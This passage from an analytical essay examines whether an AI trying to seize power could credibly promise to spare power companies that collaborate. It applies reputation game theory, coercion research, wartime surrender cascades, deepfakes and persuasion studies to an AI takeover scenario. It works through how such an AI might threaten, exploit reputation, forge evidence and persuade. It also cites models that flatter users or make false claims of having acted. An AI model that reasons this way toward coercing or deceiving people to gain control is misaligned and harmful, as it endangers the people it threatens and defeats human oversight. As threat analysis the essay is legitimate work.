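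In 1997, Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas described the condition closest to the AI's letter. They supposed that the actor might be a type that punishes the audience for failing to respond as it wants. The audience should then eventually give in to an actor that behaves like this type. If the AI punished resisters, it would push the companies to try submitting, and they could learn by doing so whether it was safe.

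All three results assume that the game continues after the audience submits. An audience that submits and is harmed can then return to resistance, and its loss is small compared with what is at stake in the many later rounds. If submission lets the AI win outright, the companies can't return to resistance. The results also assume that the actor is much more patient than the audience. Wolitzky explains that if both are equally patient, the good conduct the actor is willing to offer grows only in proportion to the proof the audience can demand. An AI working to a deadline might be less patient than the companies.

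### How a reputation wears out

An AI that earned a reputation for sparing collaborators might still lose it. In 2004 Martin Cripps, Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that an actor imitating a commitment type (a type that always follows a fixed strategy) eventually loses its reputation for being that type if its audience sees its conduct only through noisy signals.

Suppose an audience is 99 per cent sure that the AI always spares collaborators. It believes that any other kind of AI would spare half of them, and that one report in ten is wrong. The audience then receives a report that the AI has harmed a collaborator. The chance of such a report is 10 per cent if the AI always spares collaborators, because the report would have to be wrong, and 50 per cent if it is another kind of AI. The audience's confidence falls only to about 95 per cent, and three favourable reports bring it back above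 99.

An AI that understood this could harm a collaborator whenever the gain outweighed a drop of a few points in the audience's belief that it spares collaborators. Once its reputation had recovered, it would have the same reason to do so again. Over a long enough period, the audience works out what kind of AI it faces, because real betrayals add up while false reports average out.

The theorem requires that the actor gain something in the short run by betraying an audience that trusts it. If harming collaborators brought the AI no benefit, this process would not wear down its reputation. The signals must also be good enough to reveal the actor's conduct in the long run. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem does not specify when the reputation will be lost, and Wolitzky points out that it does not contradict Fudenberg and Levine. Their guarantee concerns the actor's average payoff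 from the start of the game, which for any given degree of patience depends mostly on the early rounds. A quick takeover attempt might end before the AI's reputation wore out.

People may also forget. Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which the audience sees only a limited stretch of the actor's past and decides how far to trust it. After each betrayal, trust gradually grows again. Once the visible record is clean, an actor that is not committed to good conduct always betrays the audience, and the cycle restarts.

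This is nearly the opposite of Pei's 2023 result, in which a clean recent record was a safe guide. The results differ because Liu and Skrzypacz assume that an actor gains more from betrayal when the audience trusts it more, while Pei assumes that the actor then gives up less by behaving well. Liu and Skrzypacz's assumption seems closer to the situation in a takeover, because a company that trusted the AI might give it access to control rooms and dismantle its own defences.

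### Can people tell who will keep a promise?

The MIRI researchers also rely on pooling when they argue, in their essay on *If Anyone Builds It*, that people could not tell an AI's real commitment from a lie. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter piece on the same website, adds that an AI that does not value honesty for its own sake gains nothing by keeping deals, because people treat betrayers and deal-keepers alike.

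A deal can still make sense when one side cannot tell whether the other is honest. In the longer essay's used-car comparison, a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who cares only about expected value should buy if the car is more than 80 per cent likely to work. At a price of $3,000, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. But the essay also argues that the odds get worse when the seller knows that the buyer cannot tell, because such a seller deals honestly with mechanics and sells the broken cars to everyone else.

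The MIRI researchers describe how two parties could overcome the problem. In a 2014 paper, they studied programs that could read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of these, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and any two versions of FairBot cooperate with each other. To use this method on a young AI, people would have to predict from its internal workings how a much more capable successor would decide. The AI could offer them tools for this, but they would have to judge whether the tools were sound.

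The MIRI researchers grant that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people. They expect that a superintelligence would not keep those deals, and they say we should think of it as a different person. They note that most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four. If that is right, even a record of sincerely sparing collaborators would be poor evidence about the system that eventually wins.

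On a more hopeful view, an AI could trade with people as companies do, by selling its labour, owning property and taking jobs in management. The usual penalties for breaking contracts would give it reason to keep its word. If an AI can convince people that it will reward them for helping it seize power, it should also be able to convince them to trade with it peacefully, and it would then have less reason to seize power.

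This may well be right about an AI that courts and customers can still punish. A company could deal with such an AI without knowing whether it was honest, since an opportunist would honour the contract too. But for the same reason, years of honest trade would not show how the AI would behave once nobody could punish it. The AI that wrote to the power companies is trying to put itself beyond punishment. The MIRI researchers compare this situation to that of European powers that broke treaties with Native American peoples who could no longer resist, though they add that other rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously.

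### Cases that would tell the two apart

A case of sparing distinguishes an honest AI from an opportunist only if the opportunist would probably have done harm in the same position. Suppose the companies learn of a case in which betrayal would clearly have benefited the AI, and they think an opportunist would have held back only one time in five. The likelihood ratio is then 5. If belief in the honest AI starts at 25 per cent, where it stalled under the earlier record, one such case raises it to about 63 per cent and a second raises it to 89.

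Sparing a collaborator proves something only when betrayal would have gained the AI more than its reputation is worth, and such cases are rare while other people are still watching. If the AI expects its reputation to bring benefits worth 100, sparing a contractor whose betrayal would gain it 1 proves nothing. The companies would also have to know that the temptation was real, but they cannot observe what the AI values, and an opportunist could easily exaggerate how much it had given up.

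Investigators could look for cases in which the AI spared a collaborator when it thought nobody would find out. An opportunist would gain no reputation from this, so it would be strong evidence of honesty. But a secret case can only serve as a precedent if somebody discovers it later, and the AI must not have foreseen the discovery. Investigators could also set up such cases by giving the AI a chance to harm a collaborator while seemingly unobserved.

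These traps quickly lose value if the AI suspects them, and an opportunist that suspected every trap would pass every test. If an opportunist suspects a trap 80 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does, each passed test has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.8, or 1.25. Starting from 25 per cent, raising belief that the AI is honest above the 0.37 benchmark takes three passed tests, and raising it above 0.65 takes eight.

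How the AI treated collaborators after it had won would be the most revealing evidence, but by then people would already have decided whether to collaborate.

### What one kept promise does to opinion

People may trust a good record more than this reasoning justifies. Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of a single kept agreement in a March 2018 survey experiment with 1,028 people in the United States. Respondents imagined advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers, and threatened to pressure American forces in the region if the United States refused.

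The experiment randomly varied China's past conduct. All respondents read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands. Half were then told that China had kept the agreement for five years and that Vietnam was grateful. The other half were told that China had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate and that Vietnam doubted any compromise would ever satisfy China.

Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces even if the United States gave in. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not" and higher scores mean more faith in China's restraint, the average was 1.72 after the broken agreement and 2.06 after the kept one. The kept agreement also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. It had no detectable effect on how much they believed the threat, so restraint towards Vietnam did not make China look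 weak. When the experiment described China as militarily stronger, respondents believed its threats more and its assurances less.

Ordinary citizens might be worse at this kind of reasoning than officials, so Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. With other characteristics held constant, the kept agreement raised this group's belief in the assurance by about 25 per cent more than in the full sample, and reduced their willingness to resist by about 50 per cent more. These differences are uncertain because the group is small, but they give no sign that better-educated people ignore a good record.

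A single precedent can therefore change opinion, but the average respondent still thought betrayal about as likely as not. Even that shift may overstate what an AI could gain from its first good case. The experiment compared a kept agreement with a broken one, and a kept agreement might add less when people start with no record. Respondents also learned within minutes about a record that China would have needed five years to produce, and the facts came from national security experts with Vietnam's own testimony attached.

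### Why targets expect punishment anyway

In the survey, China had kept its promise to Vietnam without carrying out any threat that respondents read about. The AI, by contrast, would be wrecking resisters' grids while it spared collaborators. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that when a coercer acts to make its threat more believable, it tends to make its assurance less believable, which he calls the assurance dilemma.

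Max Abrahms, whose work Cebul and colleagues discuss, gives a psychological reason. Using the case of terrorists, he argues that people infer a group's aims from its methods, so they assume an extremely violent group has extreme aims and doubt that concessions will satisfy it. If an AI wrecked grids to prove its threat, the remaining companies might conclude that destroying grids was its actual goal. The survey cannot be used to measure the size of this effect because it did not vary whether China had carried out earlier threats.

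Pauly adds several reasons why a coercer might punish a target that has complied. The coercer may have been dishonest from the start, like Japan, which kept its diplomats talking to the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. Or it may want to impress onlookers. In 1975, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes on Cambodia even after securing the release of the crew of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, because he wanted to show other hostage-takers what to expect. An AI that did the same would strengthen its threat but weaken its assurance that it spares those who comply.

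Even a coercer that means to spare people can lose control of its allies. In 1757 the British garrison of Fort William Henry surrendered to the French on agreed terms. France's Native allies, who had fought for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. An AI that relied on human gangs could face the same problem.

The coercer may also learn something from the concession that gives it a new reason to punish. For example, a power company that submitted and opened its systems to the AI might reveal that it had been preparing to cut the power.

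Coercers can reduce these fears without spending years building a record. Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand, showing control over allies who might spoil the deal, and telling the target how much the coercer already knows about its misdeeds. An AI could do the first and last in a single letter. Pauly argues that such steps also indicate sincerity, because a deceiver has less reason to go to the trouble. But they would take an AI very little effort, so an opportunist would probably do the same, and they would do more to calm fears of an accident than fears of a planned betrayal.

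In 2003 the United States and Britain wanted Muammar Qaddafi to give up Libya's nuclear programme. According to Pauly, the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein made their threat more believable, but Qaddafi responded by demanding assurances. The two governments kept likely spoilers out of the talks and privately showed Libya what they had learned about its black-market purchases. Qaddafi gave up the programme, but eight years later American and British air power helped to topple him.

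Iran nonetheless reached a nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers in 2015, four years after Qaddafi fell. Pauly attributes this partly to American efforts to separate the nuclear question from other disputes and to limit Congress's power over the lifting of sanctions. A famous betrayal therefore did not make every later assurance worthless. The United States withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018.

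Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes by threatening sanctions or force, 15 of which produced concessions. That figure includes partial and temporary concessions and does not show how often coercers kept their word. Coercers whose assurances nobody believes rarely get a concession, so they rarely have the chance to break a promise. Betrayals after a deal could therefore be uncommon even if targets often had good reason to expect them.

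He also distinguishes the fear that a coercer will punish the target at once from the fear that it will change its mind later. Targets care about both, but he argues that they can reach a bargain even if the coercer settles only the immediate fear. This matters for the AI because pooling stops it from proving the long-term half of its assurance but not the short-term half. In the earlier table, two cases were enough to make a company almost certain of short-term safety. A company with nothing to fall back on might submit for short-term safety alone and hope that somebody would stop the AI before it broke its word.

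But a government that gives up a weapons programme can often restart it if the coercer breaks the deal. A power company that helps the AI to win might have no way to undo that help, so it would have reason to give the long-term fear more weight than Pauly's governments did.

### Knowing whom to spare

The AI's offer also depends on its ability to tell who has cooperated. Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), distinguishes selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence. Selective violence requires information about individuals, which armed groups often need local people to supply. Without it, they harm people who obeyed as well as people who did not, so obeying no longer keeps people safe. Pauly illustrates the result with the fool in *King Lear*, who says what he likes because his masters whip him for telling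 the truth, for lying and sometimes for staying silent.

Suppose the AI harms everyone it classes as a resister and classes each party correctly 90 per cent of the time. It then harms 90 per cent of resisters and 10 per cent of collaborators, so submitting lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. At 60 per cent accuracy, submitting lowers the risk by only 20 points, and a company should submit only if what it gives up is worth less than a fifth of its grid. At 50 per cent accuracy, the AI harms both groups equally, so submitting does not lower the risk.

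The AI could easily observe whether a power company was still supplying electricity, but it would be harder to tell whether the company's engineers were secretly preparing to cut the supply at an agreed moment. Resisters can behave exactly like collaborators until they are ready to act. The AI could tolerate this risk and possibly lose its power supply, or it could attack companies it merely suspected and sometimes hit a loyal one.

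Even punishing a company that had secretly resisted could weaken the AI's promise to spare collaborators. If the AI wrecked that company's grid, the others would see it attack a company that had kept the power on. They would see this as a betrayal unless the AI could prove what the company had been planning, which the company would have every reason to deny.

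## How fast news of precedents spreads and is believed

Whether the other companies would see such an attack as a betrayal or a punishment depends on what they hear about it and whom they believe. People have to hear of a precedent and then believe the report. Where each group's safety depends on the others, each also has to know that the others believe it. Hearing the news can take minutes, but the other two steps can take much longer, and an AI could not speed them up just by sending more messages.

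### Why it matters what the others believe

In the two-group example given earlier, a group that trusts the AI's assurance resists only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other group will resist too. Suppose company A already believes the assurance, and thinks company B will resist with a probability of 40 per cent if B also believes it and 90 per cent if B does not. A will then resist as long as it thinks the chance that B believes the assurance is below about 47 per cent.

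Now suppose A has read the same report of a spared collaborator but thinks it is forged. A resists as long as it is more than 50 per cent sure that B will resist too. But once A is over 80 per cent sure that B believes the report, A submits anyway. The AI therefore doesn't have to convince everyone, as long as each company thinks the others are convinced.

How the news arrives therefore matters. If all five companies watch the same broadcast, each knows at once that the others have seen it. Five private letters with the same content would leave each company guessing what the others had received and how they had interpreted it. The resisters could likewise coordinate by announcing publicly that they will all cut the power on the same day.

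### A bank run in two days

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 suggests how fast a connected public can act when all three delays are short. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Fox Business's *Silicon Valley Bank* reports that Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later said that uninsured depositors took the bank's actions as a sign of distress and that talk of a run surged on social media. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on Thursday. The bank expected another $100 billion to leave on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

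Barr told Congress that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors tried to withdraw $142 billion over the two days (The Washington Times, 2023). Fortune (2023) put Thursday's $42 billion at 20 per cent of the bank's assets, so the two-day total was about two-thirds of them. Barr called it "an extraordinary scale and speed of a run that I had not ever seen" (Insurance Journal, *Fed Official Tells Congress Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure*, 2023).

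The bank had published the bad news itself, so depositors had no need to question whether it was genuine. They could see online that others were alarmed. Expecting everyone else to withdraw was reason enough to withdraw first, whether or not they thought the bank was insolvent.

A depositor who joined the bank run had somewhere safe to put the money and lost almost nothing if the alarm proved false. A power company that gives in to the AI has no such safe option, because it doubts that giving in will protect it. The bank run is therefore good evidence of how fast people can act on a shared fear, but much weaker evidence of how fast they would come to trust an assurance.

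A run can also stop quickly. On Sunday 12 March the US government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, which removed the advantage of withdrawing first. A government that could credibly promise to rebuild any grid the AI wrecked would similarly weaken the threat, although rebuilding a grid takes much longer than guaranteeing a deposit.

### How surrender spreads between battles

Soldiers who surrender are closer to the power companies' position, because they put themselves in the enemy's hands. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, treat surrender as a coordination problem. In their model, a soldier who fights gets 1 − *c* if enough comrades also fight and −*c* if too many surrender, while a soldier who surrenders gets 0. He therefore fights only if he thinks the chance that enough comrades will fight is greater than *c*. Good treatment of prisoners raises *c*, and harsh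 punishment of deserters lowers it.

Small changes in *c* can have large effects. Suppose an army can lose 40 per cent of its soldiers and still function, and each soldier has a fairly accurate private impression of this. A soldier who is undecided has no idea whether he is more or less pessimistic than his comrades, so he treats every rate of surrender from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. He then puts the chance that the army holds at 40 per cent. If *c* is 0.35, he fights and so does nearly everyone else. If reports of good treatment raise *c* to 0.45, nearly everyone gives up. (The appendix to the 2017 draft puts the tipping point at 1 − *c*, but the payoffs in the same appendix imply *c*.)

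To test the idea, Lehmann and Zhukov collected data on 597 battles in 82 wars between states from 1939 to 2011. They compared the number of soldiers who surrendered in each battle with the number who had surrendered earlier in the same war. When earlier surrenders from the same army were one standard deviation higher, the logged number surrendering in the current battle was 0.27 standard deviations higher. For earlier surrenders by other armies facing the same enemy, the figure was 0.24. With controls for the size of the battle, relative power and other factors, the estimates fell to about 0.21 and 0.12.

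In a simulation of an average summer battle for the Soviet army in the Second World War, increasing the number of recent Soviet prisoners from zero to 300,000 raised predicted surrenders in the next battle from about 69,000 to 297,000. When the 300,000 prisoners came from other armies fighting the same enemy, predicted surrenders rose from about 93,000 to 222,000. People seem to learn more from those who resemble them, which suggests that an electricity company would pay more attention to another electricity company's fate than to a contractor's.

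Armies that are losing badly might surrender repeatedly even if nobody copied anybody. Lehmann and Zhukov checked this by replacing past surrenders in their analysis with past casualties and with the ratio of enemy to friendly losses. Neither had a clear effect, but data were available for only 371 observations. The estimate for loss ratios in the same army was 0.10, with a range of −0.03 to 0.22, so the effect could be almost as large as the one they attribute to precedent.

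Lehmann and Zhukov's most relevant result for the AI's assurance is that earlier surrenders by an army predicted later ones by the same army when the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions on prisoners, but had no discernible effect when the enemy had not. They call this evidence tentative. It fits the idea that soldiers follow others in surrendering only if they think they would survive it.

About three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity, even though Germany had ratified the 1929 Geneva convention on prisoners of war. Many of the soldiers captured in 1941 had been encircled and had little choice, so their surrender is weak evidence that they trusted the Germans. It does show that hundreds of thousands of soldiers can surrender to a captor who will let most of them die.

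The study measures how strongly surrender spreads but gives no speed in days. In the best-fitting model, soldiers gave surrenders from long ago almost as much weight as recent ones. News of a surrender can also strengthen resistance. In one version of the model, soldiers learn that some comrades gave up, but not how many, and when the army holds together anyway, they conclude that it is tougher than they had thought. If one power company gave in and the AI still struggled, the other four might likewise conclude that resistance to the AI is stronger than they had thought.

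### Afghanistan, 2021

The Taliban took most of Afghanistan's provincial capitals in ten days, but they had been arranging surrenders for much longer. Susannah George of the Washington Post traced the collapse to deals in rural villages in early 2020, around the time the United States agreed to withdraw its troops. The Taliban were offering government forces money for their weapons, though Afghan officials often described the deals as ceasefires. Over the next year and a half, the bargaining moved up to districts and then to provincial capitals.

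In May 2021, as American troops began to leave, Taliban fighters surrounded seven outposts in Laghman province. David Zucchino and Najim Rahim of the New York Times reported that the Taliban sent village elders to tell the men inside to surrender or die. All seven outposts had surrendered by mid-May. At least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and received safe passage to the provincial centre, which the government still held. At least 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered after such talks that month.

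The soldiers therefore heard the news from people they could recognise and question. The men from Laghman were also unusually good witnesses. Their arrival in government territory proved that the Taliban had let them go, and the Taliban could no longer punish them there for what they said.

On 16 June, Taliban fighters killed 22 Afghan commandos in Faryab province. On 13 July, CNN broadcast footage of commandos coming out to surrender, followed by gunfire and bodies. Afghans had learned of the unit's defeat long before, but the evidence that its men had died while surrendering took almost four weeks to reach an international audience. The Taliban told CNN that the footage was fake and that the government was using it to discourage surrender.

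The effect of the killings on later decisions is unclear. Surrenders increased in the following weeks, but the killings may have mattered more to other commandos, who had reason to suspect that an offer made to village police did not extend to them. The government's remaining soldiers also had to weigh one well-documented betrayal against many local cases in which the Taliban had let people go.

The first provincial capital, Zaranj, fell on 6 August. Kunduz followed on 8 August, Herat on 12 August and Kandahar by the next day. In Ghazni, which also fell on 12 August, the governor left under an agreement with the Taliban, and government forces then arrested him. Jalalabad surrendered without a fight on the morning of 15 August, and the Taliban entered Kabul that day after President Ashraf Ghani fled.

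Trust in the Taliban's terms is only one possible explanation for the collapse of Afghan forces. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a US government watchdog, concluded in 2022 that the most important cause was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors. Afghan forces had depended on American air strikes and on foreign mechanics to keep their own aircraft flying. Some police in Laghman had gone five months without pay, and ammunition and food were short. A soldier in these conditions might surrender even if he had little trust in the Taliban's promise, because staying at his post looked worse.

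Two days after taking Kabul, the Taliban announced a general amnesty. *A Barrier to Securing Peace* (2023), a report by the UN mission in Afghanistan, recorded at least 800 violations against former officials and members of the security forces by the end of June 2023, including at least 218 killings. Almost half the killings were in the first four months. The security forces had about 300,000 members on paper, so the recorded killings amount to fewer than one for every thousand members. The true number is probably higher, and many others were arrested or tortured. The amnesty therefore mostly protected people's lives but was unreliable beyond that. Nobody could have known this during the ten days in August.

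### Syria, 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 12 days. On 27 November 2024, a coalition led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that had once belonged to al-Qaeda, attacked government positions west of Aleppo. Its fighters entered the city on 29 November and held most of it the next day. They took Hama on 5 December and Homs on the night of 7 December. By the morning of 8 December, Assad had fled and the rebels were in Damascus.

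HTS had prepared assurances for several audiences. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Mohammad al-Jolani, ordered his fighters to protect civilians in Aleppo. The group issued statements promising safety to Christians, Kurds and others, and urged Alawites, the minority Assad belonged to, to break with the government. It called on soldiers to defect and promised them safety if they did. On 9 December the new authorities announced an amnesty for conscripts.

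Aleppo was the first large test, and journalists could report on it within days. Residents described shops reopening, and clergy said church services were continuing. Those accounts reached Hama and Homs while people there were still deciding what to do. Near Hama, the largely Ismaili town of Salamiyah let the rebels in after local leaders negotiated with them.

The reports from Aleppo described less than a week of restraint by HTS, while the world's press was watching and the group still had most of the country to win. Even an opportunist would have behaved well in that position. HTS also had a longer record in Idlib, which it had governed for years. It had imprisoned critics there, but since 2022 it had also courted local Christians and Druze. The reputation that seemed to form in a week therefore drew on several years of earlier conduct, not all of it reassuring.

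The army had other reasons to dissolve. Conscripts earned very little, and on 4 December, a week into the offensive, Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers. Russia was occupied in Ukraine. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad earlier in the war, and Iran did not send enough help to replace it. Each soldier could also see that others were leaving. All of these explanations could be true together, and the speed of the collapse does not show how much each contributed.

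In early March 2025, three months after the victory, fighters loyal to the old government attacked the new government's forces on the coast. Members of those forces and armed civilians then killed many Alawites. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Syria reported in August 2025 that the violence had killed about 1,400 people, most of them civilians. It found no evidence that the central authorities had planned the killings. The promise still failed to protect many people who had not resisted, and they could have learned little about the risk from the good reports from Aleppo.

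### When anyone can forge the evidence

In both wars, people who heard a report could usually assume it was based on something a person had seen. They could no longer assume this if an AI were able to fabricate video, witnesses and messages. An early example of such fabrication came in March 2022, when a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The forgery was crude, and Zelensky was free to reply, which he did the same day with a video of his own.

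People are poor at recognising forgeries from the picture or sound alone. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers and found that participants classified about 56 per cent of items correctly, which was not reliably better than guessing. Much of the material was made with older tools than those now available. Software can do better on forgeries like those it was trained on, but an audience would have to trust the software and whoever ran it.

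The AI could invent as many grateful collaborators as it liked, but an audience that knows about forgery will discount the real ones too. Suppose a company is 25 per cent sure that the AI spares collaborators and sees a video that appears to show a spared engineer at work. If such a video would appear 95 per cent of the time when the AI had spared her and 5 per cent of the time when it had not, the company's confidence rises to 86 per cent. If the AI could and would fake the video 90 per cent of the time when it had not spared her, confidence rises only to 26 per cent, so even a genuine video would be almost no evidence.

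Easy forgery weakens the AI's threat much less than its promise to spare collaborators. A company can send someone to check whether a neighbouring region has lost power, and customers there will notice the blackout themselves. The AI could still lie about having caused a blackout, or exaggerate how many it could cause. But restraint was already harder to prove than harm, because it depends on testimony while harm leaves physical traces, and easy forgery widens that gap.

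It also helps people deny things that happened. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation.

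False denials of written reports raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and by 0.21 when they blamed political opponents. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a denial. Three of the four tests of denials against video showed no clear benefit. Participants who read the denials did not consistently believe the scandal less, so some may simply have welcomed an excuse to stay loyal. In a separate experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

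People may since have come to trust video less. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, ran a small experiment in early 2024 with 182 German-speaking participants. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, then saw either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The deepfake claim also made them more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the footage.

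This comparison probably overstates the benefit of lying. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so it may itself have lowered the ratings. The experiment didn't test this, because every group saw a reply. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that the change in beliefs about the video accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference, about a sixth.

A liar's dividend would be useful to the AI after a betrayal. It could call footage of a wrecked collaborator a forgery, as the Taliban did with footage of the commandos, and some companies would be unsure what to believe. But the comparison with politicians is limited, because their supporters wanted to go on supporting them and participants lost nothing if they were wrong about a scandal. A company deciding whether to give the AI control of its grid has more reason to be careful, and might respond to doubt about both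 stories by believing neither.

### How far persuasion could help

If evidence no longer settles the matter, the AI could still try to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a June 2026 preprint that has since been revised, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinion by about 14 percentage points more than a chat about something neutral did. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had prepared for them, moved it by 8.3 points.

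The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered little, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. An AI could therefore give a company's staff a large number of plausible details about collaborators it had spared, and have the same conversation with thousands of people at once.

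In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, but each participant had at most £1 at stake.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether an AI can persuade people to trust its own promises. Their participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and their partner had not threatened them and had nothing obvious to gain. A power company would know it was dealing with an AI that wanted something from it and had wrecked a neighbour's grid. The researchers add that their participants had volunteered for online studies, and that an AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts.

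The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI could repeat its arguments, but nobody has shown whether repetition would sustain the effect. Fading would hardly matter in a takeover attempt that lasted a few days, but over months people would have time to compare what the AI had told them.

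### Witnesses who are hard to fake

A company that distrusted what its screens showed could send an engineer to a collaborator's control room to check that the equipment worked and speak to people she had known for years. With only five companies, she might visit all the others within a week. That would be slower than sending a message but faster than building a record of restraint, which takes months or years.

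Personal contact becomes much less useful as the audience grows. Suppose everyone who believes the engineer's story visits and convinces one new person a day. The story then takes 14 days to reach 10,000 people, when the average listener is about seven retellings away from the engineer. If each retelling has a one in ten chance of reversing the story, this listener hears the correct version only about 60 per cent of the time. People could shorten the chain by relying on a few trusted inspectors, but the AI's targets would then have to wait their turn.

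If the companies had exchanged keys in person before the crisis, a digital signature would show that a message came from a particular colleague's key, but not that the colleague was writing freely. A collaborator under the AI's power has every reason to praise it, whether or not it deserves praise. The best witness is someone who collaborated, left the AI's reach and has nothing to fear from telling the truth, like the soldiers who walked out of Laghman. An AI that wanted believable witnesses would have to let some collaborators go, including any who might speak against it.

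The AI's opponents could publicise every broken promise. They could also invent betrayals, using the same tools that the AI would use to invent acts of mercy. An invented betrayal would be hard for the AI to deny convincingly, because a real betrayer would also deny it.

Inventing betrayals would work best the first time the AI's opponents tried it. Suppose a company is 75 per cent sure that the AI is honest, and thinks a dishonest AI would be reported for betrayal 70 per cent of the time. If the company expects false reports about an honest AI only 2 per cent of the time, one report cuts its confidence to 8 per cent. After opponents have been caught lying, it might expect false reports 40 per cent of the time, and one report would then cut its confidence only to 63 per cent. Opponents who invent too many betrayals could therefore end up protecting an AI that had really betrayed someone.

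## Whether one copy's conduct speaks for the others

A power company that has confirmed that an AI spared a collaborator still has to find out which copy did so. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, and thousands can run at once. The copy that spared a contractor last month may not be the one that now has access to the company's control room, and the two may behave differently.

A perfect record of sparing collaborators does little to reassure a company that doubts whether the AI's copies are alike. Suppose the company would have put its chance of being spared at 20 per cent without any precedents, and the AI has spared every known collaborator. If the company thinks there is a probability *c* that the copy it faces will act as the earlier copies did, and otherwise keeps its original guess, its estimate is 0.2 + 0.8*c*. This exceeds the lower benchmark of 0.37 only if *c* is above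 about 21 per cent, and exceeds 0.65 only if *c* is above about 56 per cent.

### What copies would have to share

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to an input. Two copies with the same weights can still behave differently because they receive different inputs. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so even the same input can lead to different answers. One copy's conduct is a good guide to another's only if they have similar weights and instructions. The second copy must also know about the promise and have as much reason to keep it as the first did.

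Any of these can be missing. The second copy might run an older version of the model, or have instructions to secure the electricity supply at any cost. It might have spent a week on a task where nobody mentioned the promise. Or the first copy might have spared a contractor whose help the AI still needed, while the second deals with a company it no longer needs.

Later training can change how every copy behaves without changing the model's name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. A person who had learned in March what to expect from GPT-4o was briefly dealing with a different system under the same name.

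A copy can also make a promise it cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" although it will not run again until the user writes. They gave several models 293 requests that invite such promises, such as remembering an allergy for the next conversation, and varied the tools each model had. With no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small models made an impossible promise, or falsely claimed to have already acted, in 45.9 per cent of responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent, but it also judged its own answers.

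The small models' failures fell by nearly half when their instructions included a short paragraph on what they could and could not do. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a few lines of instructions can greatly change how often a model's promises can be relied on.

Tang and colleagues also repeat a standard result from the theory of commitments, that one agent cannot directly commit another. A copy that promises to leave a grid alone next year may be speaking for copies that do not exist yet. Those copies need something that binds them to the promise, such as a shared memory, a standing order, or a central copy that the others obey. An AI with its own data centres could set this up far more easily than a chatbot could, but the company could not tell from outside whether it had done so.

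### How models keep their word in games

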